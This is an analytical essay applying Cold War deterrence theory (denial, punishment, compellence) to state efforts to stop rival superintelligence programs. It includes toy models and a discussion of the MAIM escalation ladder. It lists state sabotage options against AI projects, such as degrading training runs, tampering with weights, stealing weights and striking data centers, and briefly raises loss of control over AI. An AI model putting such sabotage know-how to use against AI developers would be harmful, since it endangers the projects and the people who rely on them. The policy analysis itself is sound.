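# Deterring AI Development Programs: Threats to Disable the Project and Threats to Impose Other Costs

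## Two kinds of threat and the AI program as their object

Deterrence is the attempt to keep another party from doing something by shaping what it expects to happen if it tries. The practice is old, but most of the theory dates from the first decades of the nuclear age, when American scholars asked how a country could discourage attacks it might be unable to stop. Since 2025 several writers on AI policy have applied that theory to AI development. In their scenario one state, the deterrer, wants to keep another, the target, from building superintelligence, which *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) defines as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks.

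A state might want to stop such a program because a rival that built and controlled a superintelligence could dominate every other country, perhaps by finding a way around their nuclear weapons. It might also fear that the rival would lose control of the AI, which would endanger everyone, including the state itself.

The deterrer can threaten to disable the program or threaten something else that the target values. Hendrycks and his co-authors emphasize disabling the program in their proposal, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Older deterrence theory has names for both options.

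### Denial and punishment

The political scientist Glenn Snyder distinguished deterrence by denial from deterrence by punishment in a 1959 monograph and took the subject further in *Deterrence and Defense* (1961). Deterrence by denial discourages an act by making it likely to fail, as when a state arms an ally so that it can resist an invasion. A 1960 definition, quoted in the Australian Navy's bibliography *Deterrence by Denial* (2025), refers to a "capability to deny the other party any gains from the move". Deterrence by punishment leaves the act possible but attaches a cost to it, as when a state threatens an invader with economic sanctions. According to *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, this cost lies outside the act, so the target would end up worse off even if it succeeded.

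Car theft is an everyday example of the difference. Swan's *Traditional Deterrence, Contemporary Insecurity*, a review of a book on denial, mentions anti-theft devices, cameras and the habit of leaving nothing valuable in the car. A steering lock makes the theft likely to fail, and an empty back seat leaves little to gain. Under the threat of prison, the thief can still take the car and its contents, but has reason to expect to regret it. Cameras arguably work like the threat of prison, since they do not hold the car in place and worry a thief mostly because they help the police.

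The standard military example is the defense of Western Europe during the Cold War. NATO could try to deter a Soviet invasion by denial, with troops able to halt it, or by punishment, with the threat of American nuclear strikes. Yamashita's *Glenn Snyder's Deterrence Theory and NATO's Deterrence Strategy during the Cold War* describes NATO as relying heavily on the nuclear threat because its ground forces were much weaker than the Soviet Union's. Europeans began to doubt that threat once the Soviet Union could strike the American mainland in return.

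Snyder also separated deterrence from defense. Deterrence works on an enemy's intentions, while defense reduces what the enemy is able to do. A tank division can deter an invasion beforehand and defend against it once it begins. *Beyond deterrence* (Zilincik and Sweijs, 2023) counts this among the advantages of denial, since the deterrer still has something useful if deterrence fails. Punishment provides no such fallback. In *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the opening chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, the economist Thomas Schelling observes that carrying out the American threat to kill a hundred million people in the Soviet Union would have done nothing to stop a Soviet attack, especially if the killing came afterward.

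Punishment relies on what Schelling calls the power to hurt, which he contrasts with brute force. Brute force has to overcome the enemy's strength and succeeds when it is used, whereas the power to hurt depends on the enemy's wants and fears and works best when held in reserve. The side making the threat needs to know what the other side values. The victim has to understand which behavior will bring the pain and believe that complying will prevent it, since a victim who expects to die regardless has no reason to cooperate.

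This contrast implies that the two threats require different knowledge when the target is an AI program. To threaten a training project, the deterrer must find out where it runs and how it could break. If the deterrer instead threatens trade or distant military bases, it must judge how much the target's leaders care about those things compared with superintelligence, which is harder to observe.

Denial and punishment are hard to separate even in the classic cases. Yamashita reports Snyder's own warning that nobody can draw "an absolutely sharp distinction" between the two functions. An army that cannot hold its ground may still deter an invader by making conquest too bloody. Schelling's example is the fifteenth-century Swiss, who gained political influence partly by how stubbornly they fought in battles they lost. In the next chapter, he calls such resistance a "coercive" defense because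 it works by increasing the losses an invader must accept to succeed. Similarly, sabotage that could never stop an AI project but would make it far more expensive deters in the way that punishment does, even though it targets only the project.

### Deterring an act and stopping one already begun

That second chapter, *The Art of Commitment*, also contains Schelling's best-known distinction, between deterrence and compellence. Deterrence aims to keep an adversary from starting something. Compellence, a word Schelling adopted for want of a better one, aims to make the adversary do something, which includes stopping. Suppose a driver parks across a road. The parked car deters passively, because anyone who drives up must now decide whether to collide. An approaching driver who wants the road clear has a harder task, because he must go so fast that only the parked driver can avert the crash.

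Deterrent and compellent threats differ in several practical ways. A deterrent threat can stand indefinitely, but a compellent threat needs a deadline because the target can otherwise keep putting off compliance. A compellent threat also has to specify how far the target must reverse course, while a demand not to act is already clear. For a compellent threat to work, the target has to believe that complying will end the matter rather than invite another demand. Complying is also humiliating because the state visibly gives in to pressure, whereas a deterred state can say it never meant to cross the line.

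Before the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the United States warned the Soviet Union against placing missiles in Cuba. The Soviets placed them anyway, so President Kennedy had to shift from deterring their placement to getting them removed, and he had to take the next overt step. Schelling thinks the naval blockade succeeded partly because it recovered some of the advantages of deterrence. Once the ships were in position, they could wait, and Soviet captains had to decide whether to sail on.

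Schelling adds that a threat against continuing something already under way is much like compellence, and the leading AI programs are already running. Hendrycks's example of a red line (the act that triggers the deterrer's response) is the start of an "intelligence recursion," in which thousands of AI systems carry out AI research without human researchers. A threat issued before the recursion begins is deterrent, but the same threat issued a week after it begins is compellent and raises the problems of setting deadlines and proving compliance. A demand that a country halt advanced AI development altogether is compellent from the outset. The boundary between the two kinds of threat may be hard to locate in practice because, as MIRI points out, the help that AI systems give to AI researchers grows smoothly.

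Threats against the program also differ from threats against other things in what Schelling calls connectedness, the link between what the threatener demands and what the threatener does. In his illustration, the Soviets want an American airline to stop flying to Berlin. If they harass its planes in the Berlin air corridor, everyone can see what the quarrel is about and when it would end. If they harass its polar flights instead and explain that Berlin is the reason, the airline may wonder whether the harassment would stop if it complied, or whether other demands would follow. An attack on a data center likewise shows what the attacker objects to. With sanctions on shipping or a strike on a naval base, the deterrer has to explain the connection, and the target has to decide whether to believe the explanation.

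### Denial by defense and denial by attack

Denial usually means defending what an adversary might try to seize, as NATO did by stationing troops on its own territory in the path of the Soviet army. An AI program would produce its gains inside the target's own borders, without seizing anything the deterrer holds, so the deterrer has no position to defend. The deterrer can make the project fail only by reaching into the target's territory or supply lines and breaking or withholding something before the work is finished.

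Whether this still counts as denial depends on the definition. Zilincik and Sweijs quote a definition from Snyder, also from 1960, in which denial means having forces that can block an enemy from making territorial gains. Sabotaging a data center does not fit that definition, but it easily fits the broader wording about denying "any gains."

Zilincik and Sweijs sort denial by when it takes effect. A state can frustrate an adversary's military power before that power exists, while it is on its way to the target, in battle, or afterward by limiting the damage. They call the earliest form capability elimination. Their examples include the Allied commandos who attacked heavy water plants in the Second World War to hold back the German nuclear program, and Stuxnet, the American and Israeli computer weapon that sabotaged Iranian nuclear facilities. Strategists of cyber conflict have similarly argued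 that denial in cyberspace should rest on operations that disrupt attackers at the source as well as on better defenses at home.

Other writers resist the extension. Zilincik (2026), in *Legacies Worth Considering*, traces the disagreement to two traditions. Naval thinkers used "denial" to mean keeping an enemy from moving freely at sea, and regarded it as defensive. The theorists of nuclear coercion used it to mean frustrating an adversary's aims, with no settled preference for defensive or offensive means. Scholars of a possible war with China still disagree about whether strikes on the Chinese mainland would count as denial. Writers on AI deterrence follow the nuclear theorists, and this usage is defensible because what matters to the target in both cases is whether the attempt will fail.

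The change from defense to attack has a drawback, however. A defending army can wait for the invader to fire first, but a deterrer that plans to disable a data center must itself make the first hostile move across a border, possibly in peacetime, against a country that has attacked nobody. The threatened act is a preventive attack, one made now to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that the idea has a history, recalling that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear program in the early 1960s.

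The precedents are also limited evidence about deterrence. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists the sabotage of the German, Iranian and North Korean nuclear programs as models for what states might do to AI projects. These operations were brute force in Schelling's terms, meant to damage a program rather than persuade a government to abandon it. They are evidence that states will sabotage a technology they fear. For sabotage to deter, the target must know of the danger beforehand and change its plans because of it.

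### What an AI program consists of

The effectiveness of a threat of denial depends on what there is to attack. A modern AI model is a very large file of numbers called weights. Developers start with nearly random weights and run the model on enormous quantities of text and other data. After each batch, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make the model a little better at its task. This process is called a training run, and a large one can occupy many thousands of chips for weeks or months. The software periodically saves a checkpoint, which is a copy of the weights and whatever else it needs to resume from that point.

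The chips are specialized processors, and Taiwan is central to their production. Developers install them in data centers, which need high-speed connections between the machines, cooling equipment and large amounts of electricity. The program also needs researchers and engineers, as well as their algorithms, their code and what they have learned about which data and settings work.

An attacker can destroy chips, buildings, cooling plants and power lines, and the target then has to manufacture or buy new ones. Weights, checkpoints and code are files, so destroying them achieves little if a copy is stored securely elsewhere, and copies are easy to make. A training run falls between these two cases. An attacker can interrupt or spoil it, but MIRI notes that developers watch a model's performance closely during training and can return to the last checkpoint from before the damage, which limits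 the loss to the work done since.

Researchers cannot be copied, but they can teach others, and their methods survive in papers, code and memory. Methods may also need less hardware over time. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that better algorithms, better chips and training spread over many sites will eventually make big data centers unnecessary for advancing AI beyond its current frontier.

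Copying also carries a risk for the owner, because a spy can steal whatever the target can copy. A saved model also needs chips to run. Hendrycks and his co-authors expect national power to depend on both how capable a country's AI systems are and how many chips it has to run them. A state that kept every checkpoint but lost its chips could not use its models until it had replaced the chips.

### Sorting the threats

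Most threats fall into one of two kinds, depending on whether carrying them out would damage the AI program itself or harm the target in some other way while the program continued.

| Threat | Direct effect on the program | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Degrading a training run | Developers lose time and return to a checkpoint | Denial |
| Tampering with model weights | Developers have a faulty model until they notice | Denial |
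| Cutting a data center's power or cooling | The chips stand idle | Denial, or mixed if others share the supply |
| Destroying a data center | The target must replace the chips and the building | Denial |
| Blocking chip supply | Growth and repair stop; installed chips keep running | Denial, with wider economic harm |
| General economic sanctions | Little or none | Punishment |
| Striking unrelated assets | None | Punishment |

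The published proposals combine both kinds of threat. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* describes a regime that includes both sabotage, from cyberattacks up to the destruction of data centers or chip supply chains, and other retaliation against states that break the norm. The last step of escalation under MAIM is likewise broader hostilities that put non-AI assets at risk, and MIRI observes that this step moves the proposal from denial to punishment.

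Threats of punishment, such as sanctions, can also be used to defend an AI program. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) recommends that the United States commit itself to responses such as economic sanctions if another state steals model weights or attacks American AI infrastructure. A country could, without contradiction, threaten sanctions to protect its own data centers while threatening to sabotage another country's.

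Blocking chip supply is harder to classify than the table suggests. The chips that train frontier models also run ordinary commercial services, so an embargo aimed at one project also hurts the wider economy. An embargo that is already in force, whatever the target does, is an attempt to constrain the program directly. It deters only if the deterrer offers to lift it, or threatens to tighten it, depending on how the target behaves.

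The hardest example is a power plant that supplies both a data center and a city. Hendrycks and colleagues include nearby power plants among the possible targets. Disabling one would stop the chips, which is denial, but it would also cut power to homes and hospitals, which exercises the power to hurt. Schelling held that the difference between force and coercion often lies in the purpose rather than the instrument. The purpose here would become clearer if the data center switched to its own generators. A deterrer interested only in the project would then have no reason to keep the city dark, so continuing the blackout until the government gave in would be punishment.

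Schelling also noticed that the same attack can affect a population and its government differently. Londoners experienced the bombing of 1940 as pure violence, meant to frighten them. For Churchill's government, which a few casualties were not going to coerce, the bombs were a source of inefficiency because they disrupted transport and made people late for work. A blackout would likewise hurt a city's residents and disrupt work at its data center. The target's leaders would have to respond to both effects at once, probably before they knew which one the attacker had wanted.

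## What each threat must achieve to deter

A threat deters when the target expects to do worse by pushing ahead with its program than by holding back. How severe the threat must be depends on what the target hopes to gain, how likely it thinks it is to succeed, and how likely it thinks the deterrer is to act. A small model makes it easier to see how these factors matter. Its numbers are illustrative, not estimates for any real country.

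### The target's decision

Suppose that success is worth V to the target, that the program would succeed with probability p if nobody interfered, and that trying costs c. The deterrer responds with probability q. Its response defeats the program with probability d and also imposes an outside cost K, such as lost trade. Holding back is worth zero. The target goes ahead if

p(1 − qd)V − c − qK > 0.

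In a case of pure denial K is zero, and in a case of pure punishment d is zero.

Let V be 100, p be 0.8 and c be 5. With no threat, the target expects to gain 80 and spend 5, so it goes ahead. Pure denial deters only when the expected gain, 80(1 − qd), falls to 5, which requires qd to be at least about 0.94. If the target thinks the deterrer is 90% likely to act, even the threat of a perfect attack would not deter it. Under pure punishment, the expected penalty qK must reach 75, so a deterrer judged 90% likely to act would have to threaten a loss of about 83.

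When the two threats are combined, each can be weaker. If q is 0.9 and d is 0.6, the danger of sabotage cuts the target's expected gain from 80 to about 37. Subtracting the cost of trying leaves about 32, and an outside cost K of about 35 is enough to cancel that.

The results are sensitive to the size of the prize and the cost of trying:

| Case | Denial alone: required qd | Punishment alone: required qK |
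|---|---|---|
| V = 100, c = 5 | 0.94 | 75 |
| Much larger prize: V = 1,000 | 0.994 | 795 |
| Smaller prize: V = 20 | 0.69 | 11 |
| Costlier attempt: c = 40 | 0.50 | 40 |

The more a target values superintelligence, the larger the penalty needed to deter it by punishment, with no upper limit. The probability of failure needed to deter it by denial also rises, but certain failure would always be enough, because no prize justifies a project that is guaranteed to fail. Denial therefore has an advantage against a target that wants superintelligence very badly, but only if the deterrer can make failure almost certain.

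Experts disagree about how much a country would gain from sole access to superintelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, expect that it would probably bring complete dominance. The political scientist James Fearon disagrees. In a chapter of Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), he argues that a country able to destroy some of an attacker's cities remains dangerous to invade, however good the attacker's AI, and that it has many ways to keep that ability. It could even smuggle small nuclear devices into the attacker's territory. If Fearon is right, the gain would be smaller, so a modest threat may be enough to deter a country from seeking it. Rivals would also have less reason to make that threat, because the country's success would harm them less.

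The value of success to a target also depends on what would happen if it held back. If its rival would carry on and win, success is worth the direct gain plus the avoided defeat. A deterrer that keeps racing while it threatens others therefore gives them more reason to ignore the threat. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, similarly expects that the United States would probably escalate if China attacked American AI development while expanding its own, and that an offer of mutual restraint would make a settlement easier.

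Denial also depends, less obviously, on c. Karl Mueller notes in another chapter of the Perry World House volume that someone who can try cheaply has little reason not to, even if success is very unlikely. He is discussing attackers of AI facilities, but the point applies equally to the state that builds them. Frontier AI requires billions of dollars' worth of hardware, but much of it would be useful for ordinary commercial AI anyway, so c, the extra cost of trying for superintelligence, may be small.

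All of these quantities are the target's estimates. A secret weapon, however effective, adds nothing to deterrence if the target thinks d is 0.2. A target whose leaders wrongly believe their security is perfect may go ahead despite a threat that should have stopped them.

### Repeated attempts

A target that loses one training run can usually start another, so denial that looks strong against a single attempt can still leave the target a substantial chance of success over several. Suppose qd is 0.9, just below the level that deters. Each attempt then succeeds with probability 0.8 × 0.1, or 8%. If the target can try five times and the attempts are independent, its chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.92⁵, or about 34%.

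Whether this makes the target harder to deter depends on how much each retry costs. If every attempt costs another 5, a target that would not make one attempt has no reason to make five. But if the target pays the 5 only once, because its chips and code survive and it can restart for almost nothing, the deterrer must hold the chance that any of the five attempts succeeds to 5%, which requires a qd of about 0.99.

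It also matters whether the attempts are independent. The main uncertainty might be about something permanent, such as whether the target has a second data center that the deterrer cannot find. If there is a 10% chance that it does, and sabotage otherwise always works, the first attempt still succeeds 8% of the time, but five attempts succeed only about 10% of the time, because the sabotage either fails every time or never fails. Real programs probably lie between this case and full independence, and the target will also repair whatever weakness the last attack exposed, which lowers d.

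### Whether stopping costs as much as being sabotaged

Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND, an American policy research organization, raised an objection that applies to pure denial. In a passage that Hendrycks and Khoja quote, they argue that a country loses about as much by giving up its program as by having a rival sabotage it, because the program is gone either way. If so, the country may as well proceed with the program and hope that the attack fails or never comes.

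The model supports much of this objection. A target gets 0 if it stops and −5 if it tries and is sabotaged. A loss of 5 is a weak deterrent against a possible gain of 100, which is why the required qd is as high as 0.94. Denial can still deter, because a target that was sure of failing would save 5 by stopping. But the objection does show that pure denial depends almost entirely on the target's pessimism about its chances.

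The same attack is a better deterrent if the deterrer demands less than a complete halt, because the costs are then no longer equal. Hendrycks and Khoja would tie the threat of sabotage to especially risky methods, above all an intelligence recursion. A target that gave up only the recursion could keep its ordinary AI industry, while an attack on its data centers might destroy that industry too. If the industry is worth 20 and a successful attack would destroy it, the target risks losing 20 that it could have kept, and the required qd falls from 0.94 to 0.75.

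However, this remedy works only if the attack destroys more than the training run that provoked it. Such an attack is harsher, and the target would weigh the loss of its industry as it would a cost imposed outside the project. The deterrer must also distinguish a recursion from ordinary AI-assisted research. Otherwise, the target cannot be confident that it will be left alone if it complies.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that threats of sabotage are useful even if they fail to deter. Even if a rival pursued superintelligence at any cost, they argue, escalating interference would show it how seriously other states took the matter and might push it toward less risky methods. The rival would also have to spend money on protection that it could have spent on research. If it pressed on and refused to negotiate, other states would have clear evidence of its intentions before they considered anything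 more drastic.

Part of this reply concerns deterrence, because money spent on protection raises c. The table shows how much a higher c can help the deterrer, although the same protection would also reduce d. Hendrycks and Khoja do not believe that a state would race at all costs if it anticipated such a response.

The rest of the reply concerns prevention, which is a separate benefit from deterrence. Suppose that the deterrer is certain to act and that its attack works 60% of the time. The target still expects a net gain of 27, so it goes ahead, but the attack cuts the program's chance of success from 80% to 32%. If the deterrer is instead certain to impose an outside cost of 60, the target still expects a net gain of 15 and goes ahead, and its chance of success remains 80%. A threat of denial that is too weak to deter can therefore still make the program much less likely to succeed when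 the deterrer carries it out.

This is a strong argument for having the means of sabotage, but prevention lacks some of what made deterrence attractive. Hendrycks and colleagues originally compared MAIM to the nuclear standoff of the Cold War and said the vulnerability of AI projects could support a deterrence dynamic "which avoids conflict". When deterrence succeeds, nobody attacks, whereas prevention requires carrying out the attack and facing whatever retaliation follows, and in the example above the program still has about one chance in three.

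### Whether the deterrer would carry out the threat

The probability q depends largely on the deterrer's interests. Let L be the deterrer's loss if the target's program succeeds, and let E be the deterrer's expected loss from striking the program, including from retaliation. A strike that works with probability d averts an expected loss of dpL. If L is 100, E is 20 and p is still 0.8, the strike averts an expected loss of 80d, so it is worth making when d exceeds 0.25.

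This is far below the 0.94 that pure denial needs in order to deter. If an attack's chance of working lies between the two figures, the deterrer has good reason to strike and the target has good reason to go ahead with its project anyway. The threat is then credible but does not deter, and sabotage would occur even if both governments understood the situation perfectly and neither was bluffing.

The deterrer has more reason to strike as the program gets closer to success. When the program is young and p is only 0.2, a strike that costs 20 and is certain to work only breaks even. But the deterrer can wait too long. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr argues that a state that reaches superintelligence before the attack arrives could block it. A target that expects to get there first will estimate q as close to zero. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections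 put the time from a recursion to superintelligence at months to years, which would leave time to respond. Mazarr also doubts that intelligence on a rival's progress would be reliable enough to justify starting a war.

The target can also try to raise E. Delaney, who treats the United States as the leading country and China as the deterrer, suggests that China would have more to fear if the United States had publicly committed to retaliating. If such a commitment raised E from 20 to 60, the strike would be worth making only if d exceeded 0.75. If E were above 80, no strike would be worth making, even one certain to succeed. Delaney also mentions China's history of "final warnings" that came to little, which might lead Washington to mistake a real threat for a bluff. China could correct that impression by moving gradually from mild interference to more serious attacks.

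Delaney puts rough numbers on the whole sequence:

- a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone built superintelligence;
- a 60% chance that China would then take action that delayed American AI by at least six months;
- a 60% chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war.

Multiplied together, these estimates give about 25%. They are one researcher's judgments, and Delaney notes that they are not fully independent, since China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to escalate.

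Denial by attack has a weakness that denial by defense mostly lacks, because someone must choose to carry it out. Mueller describes defensive measures as predominantly unconditional, since a state pays for its fortifications and spare capacity in advance and an attacker has to reckon with them whatever anyone later decides. Threats of punishment are conditional on a later choice to act, and so is a threat to sabotage an AI program. The sabotage threat therefore lacks the credibility of an army already in the invader's path.

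### Punishment after the program succeeds

Striking the program can at least prevent it from succeeding. Suppose instead that the deterrer threatened broad sanctions, but the target went ahead and its program succeeded. If the deterrer then imposed the sanctions, it would lose trade without undoing the success. A deterrer that considers only its present interests will not impose them, and a target that foresees this will ignore the threat. This is a commitment problem because the deterrer benefits from making the threat beforehand but has no reason to carry it out afterward.

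Nuclear deterrence has the same problem in principle, but it has an advantage that punishment after superintelligence might lack. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) compares the two cases with a simple formula. Let π be the chance that a nuclear first strike disarms the victim, R the harm the attacker suffers if it does not, and I a fixed cost of striking. The first strike becomes worthwhile only if the prize exceeds

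[I + (1 − π)R] / π.

With illustrative values of I = 5 and R = 1,000, the prize must exceed about 117 if the strike has a 90% chance of disarming the victim, and 1,010 if the chance is 50%. As the victim's forces become harder to destroy, π approaches zero and the required prize grows without limit. In the paper's model of the AI race, by contrast, the winner dominates the loser in every domain, so the loser cannot credibly threaten a second strike. K would then fall toward zero just when the punishment was due.

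That conclusion depends on the assumption of total dominance, which Fearon rejects. If nuclear-armed states remain able to retaliate against a country with superintelligence, the deterrer can still punish. But the commitment problem is about whether it would be willing to, and a government that had just lost a technological race would have to decide whether revenge was worth a nuclear war.

Concern for its reputation could give the deterrer some of the missing will to punish. It may impose sanctions now so that other states believe its threats later. Suppose the sanctions cost it 15 and its reputation is worth 50 in future disputes. It will punish if those disputes are likely to arise. But if a rival's superintelligence leaves only a 20% chance that the deterrer's reputation will ever matter again, the expected benefit is 10, which is less than the sanctions cost. Reputation therefore gives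 the deterrer more reason to punish small violations early than to punish the final success.

The deterrer could also try to remove the need for a later decision. A law could impose sanctions automatically once an agreed body certified a violation, or allies could sign agreements that made it harder for any of them to back out. Another chapter in the Perry World House volume recommends a gradation of responses with "clearly specified triggers for each", which would make enforcement more credible. But a more automatic response is harder to stop if the evidence turns out to be wrong. The target may also expect the legislature to repeal the law.

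A simpler fix is to punish earlier. If sanctions begin when a program crosses a red line and end when it stops, the target has a reason to stop while stopping still matters, and the deterrer has something to gain from imposing them. However, the deterrer is then trying to make the target reverse a course it has already taken, so it faces all the difficulties of compellence.

### Dividing resources between denial and punishment

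A deterrer with a limited budget may have to choose which capability to build. *Modeling Deterrence by Denial and by Punishment* (Nakao 2019) analyzes this choice for conventional military deterrence. A defender divides a total capacity Q between denial forces D, which fight the enemy's army, and punishment forces P, which damage things the enemy's civilians value. An aggressor observes the division and then either attacks or accepts the status quo. The defender does not know exactly how much the aggressor values the status quo, so any allocation leaves some risk of war. In the basic model, the defender seeks only to minimize that risk.

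If war comes, the defender wins with probability

Dᵐ / (Dᵐ + Aᵐ),

where A is the size of the aggressor's denial forces and the exponent m is greater than 1. This is known as a contest function. The exponent gives a disproportionate advantage to the stronger side, so a small army facing a large one gains almost nothing from a few more tanks. Punishment has no effect on who wins. It adds a constant amount to the aggressor's costs for every unit that the defender builds.

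The best split between denial and punishment depends on the defender's capacity. A weak defender should spend everything on punishment, because its army would lose anyway. A middling one should spend everything on denial, because extra forces make a real difference to the outcome. A strong defender should build denial forces up to a certain level and spend the rest on punishment, because it would probably win already and more troops would add little. Nakao's examples are North Korea and terrorist organizations for weak defenders; Germany, Italy and Japan for middling ones; and the five permanent members of the UN Security Council for strong ones.

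In Nakao's numerical example, the aggressor gains 5 from winning and loses 5 from losing, each unit of punishment costs it 2, the exponent is 3, and the aggressor has 2 units of denial forces and 1 of punishment. The value it places on the status quo is equally likely to lie anywhere between −5 and 5. The defender should then switch from punishment to denial at a capacity of 1.51, and should start adding punishment again at 2.86. With these values, the chance of peace works out as the defender's chance of winning plus 0.2 for each unit of punishment, which gives the following results:

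| Defender's capacity | Peace with denial only | Peace with punishment only | Best allocation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 20% | Punishment only, 20% |
| 2 | 50% | 40% | Denial only, 50% |
| 4 | 89% | 80% | 2.86 denial and 1.14 punishment, 97% |

Nakao extends the model so that the defender cares about how a war would turn out as well as whether it happens. The same pattern appears, with thresholds of 0.98 and 2.44. The pattern depends on punishment not being too effective. Nakao notes that if each unit of punishment hurts the aggressor enough, the defender should never buy denial. In the numerical example, this happens once the harm per unit rises from 2 to about 2.65, a fairly small change that removes two of the three cases.

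A threat to disable a rival's AI program may deter little until the deterrer can disable much of that program. If the program runs at many sites, the ability to disable two of them may not deter at all. Mazarr believes that the United States and China would each have to hit hundreds of targets in the other's homeland, and that neither could do so without nuclear weapons. If Mazarr is right, even powerful states might be in the weak defender's position.

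Other parts of the model fit AI programs badly. The model describes a clash between two armies, in which being small carries a penalty, but a small team of saboteurs that found the right weakness might disable a very large project. Nakao treats denial and punishment forces as separate purchases, while acknowledging that some weapons can serve both purposes. The ability to break into computer networks is one example, since it could be used against a training run or a bank. The model also treats a lost battle as final, whereas a damaged AI program can start again.

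The most serious mismatch is that Nakao assumes the defender has the will to carry out its threats. Once the aggressor attacks, the defender automatically fights and punishes, which amounts to setting q at 1. Nakao mentions Snyder's point that states find it hard to commit themselves to punishment, but doesn't use it in the model's case for denial. If a weak deterrer's threats of punishment are also the threats its rival is least likely to believe, the advice to rely on them alone is much less convincing.

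### When the threat of preventive attack deters arming

In Nakao's model, the aggressor can see exactly what it faces, and the defender knows at once when an attack has begun. A state worried about a foreign AI program may lack that certainty. *Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro 2014) studies a closely related problem, in which one state can invest in arms that would shift the balance of power and its rival can launch a preventive war to stop it.

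Earlier theorists thought large, rapid shifts in power were enough to cause preventive wars when the shifts came from economic growth that nobody chose for military reasons. Debs and Monteiro point out that most large, rapid shifts result from deliberate military investment, which a state can decide not to make. If the investment is perfectly visible, the threat of preventive war deters it and peace prevails. If the investment may go undetected, a state may be tempted to arm in secret and present the result as an accomplished fact. Its rival knows this and may attack without conclusive evidence that the state has armed.

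Both effects appear in the illustrative model. Detection sets a ceiling on q, because the deterrer cannot respond to a program it has not noticed. If it detects only 80% of attempts, qd cannot exceed 0.8, however destructive the attack, and pure denial requires 0.94. When the deterrer is unsure whether a suspected program exists, it gains on average by striking if it puts the probability above about 28% with an attack that works 90% of the time, or above 50% with one that works half the time. Better weapons thus make striking worthwhile on weaker evidence, so an innocent state is more likely to be attacked. That also weakens deterrence, since a target that may be attacked anyway gains less by holding back.

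AI programs fall between visible and hidden investments. The Perry World House volume notes that outsiders can roughly estimate a country's computing power but find it difficult to verify what the chips are doing. A deterrer could probably see a huge new data center being built and still not know whether a recursion had begun inside it.

The line between economic growth and deliberate arming is also unclear. Companies build data centers to make money, so a government that wanted to reassure its rivals would have to restrain a profitable industry. Preventive war is a harsher threat than sabotage because it destroys much besides the program, combining a high d with a high K. The finding that force can deter a visible investment does not show that a quiet cyberattack on a training run would have the same effect.

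Each of these models treats one state as the deterrer and the other as the target, but the United States and China would each be both at once. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, models them as rivals who can each cooperate or sabotage. In the simplest version, a one-time Prisoner's Dilemma, each does better by sabotaging regardless of what the other does, so both sabotage even though cooperation would bring the highest economic growth. Root then adds decisive new weapons, repeated play and the option of a preemptive strike, and each makes the competition more unstable. Repeated play often helps players cooperate in such games, but it does not here, which is a reason to be wary of relying on reputation. Cooperation becomes possible only when Root includes cumulative dangers that threaten both countries, such as misuse of the technology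 or AI systems that pursue goals their developers did not intend.

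## The case for threatening the project itself

Deterrence by denial works only if the target expects to fail. Hendrycks and colleagues, who proposed MAIM in March 2025, think a state racing toward superintelligence should expect to fail because rivals could easily find its project and disable it. Hendrycks and Khoja defended the proposal against critics in September 2025.

### Why a large project is exposed

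A bid for superintelligence would need an enormous data center, which is hard to hide. Hendrycks says in the podcast interview *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI* (Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja, 2025) that satellites would spot a trillion-dollar facility in the desert and that people would notice if several hundred top researchers went missing. Hendrycks and Khoja add that security at most AI companies is lax. Powerful states could also block the supply of the best AI hardware for months or years. A developer could fix some of these weaknesses, but doing so would take time and effort away from the race.

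Fear of domination or a loss of control would also give rivals a motive. Critics doubt governments would see the danger in time. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that intelligence agencies already spy on rivals' technology, and military cyber units already prepare to disrupt it, even when much less is at stake.

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, a single rival that finds the risk unacceptable is enough to bring about an attack, which makes the threat considerably stronger. In the illustrative model of the previous section, pure denial worked only if the target expected about a 94% chance of being stopped. One rival with a 50% chance of stopping the project falls far short of that, but if four such rivals acted independently, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 94%. In practice, they might not be independent, because a defense that kept one of them out could keep out the rest, and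 each government might prefer to let another take the risk.

Delaney separates the proposal's descriptive claim, that threats of sabotage will hold back AI development, from its normative claim, that governments should try to make such a standoff stable. The original paper states the descriptive claim boldly, saying that MAIM "already describes the strategic picture" facing the AI superpowers. Hendrycks was more cautious in the Frazier interview that same month, where he said he was describing where the world might be later, not claiming that China already thought this way. Since deterrence depends on what the target expects, the descriptive claim is better read as a forecast about what officials will come to believe. Hendrycks and Khoja think such beliefs can change quickly, pointing out that nuclear deterrence would have sounded absurd in 1930.

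### The escalation ladder

An escalation ladder orders a state's possible responses from mild and secret to severe and open. The example in *Superintelligence Strategy* has five levels. Three marked thresholds separate the lower four, and a further step leads to broader hostilities.

| Level | Threshold crossed | Examples | Kind of threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage | None | Spying on developers' messages, devices and facilities | Neither |
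| Covert sabotage | Covert sabotage | Stealing weights, degrading training runs, making chips fail more often | Mostly denial |
| Overt sabotage | Overt sabotage | Cyberattacks on data centers or their power plants, deleting code | Denial |
| Physical attack | Kinetic | Strikes on data centers or their power plants | Denial |
| Broader hostilities | Escalation to broader hostilities | Attacks on many data centers, threats to non-AI assets | Denial and punishment |

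A deterrer uses espionage to learn whether a project is dangerous and where it is weak. Espionage does not itself stop the program or hurt the target, but every higher step on the escalation ladder depends on it.

At the next level, stealing weights takes away the target's lead but not its model. That helps a rival that fears domination, but not one that fears a loss of control over AI, since two states would then hold the dangerous system. Degrading a training run is a more direct form of denial because it hinders the model's development. Training is unpredictable even without interference, so developers may mistake an attack for a fault of their own, which limits the diplomatic damage.

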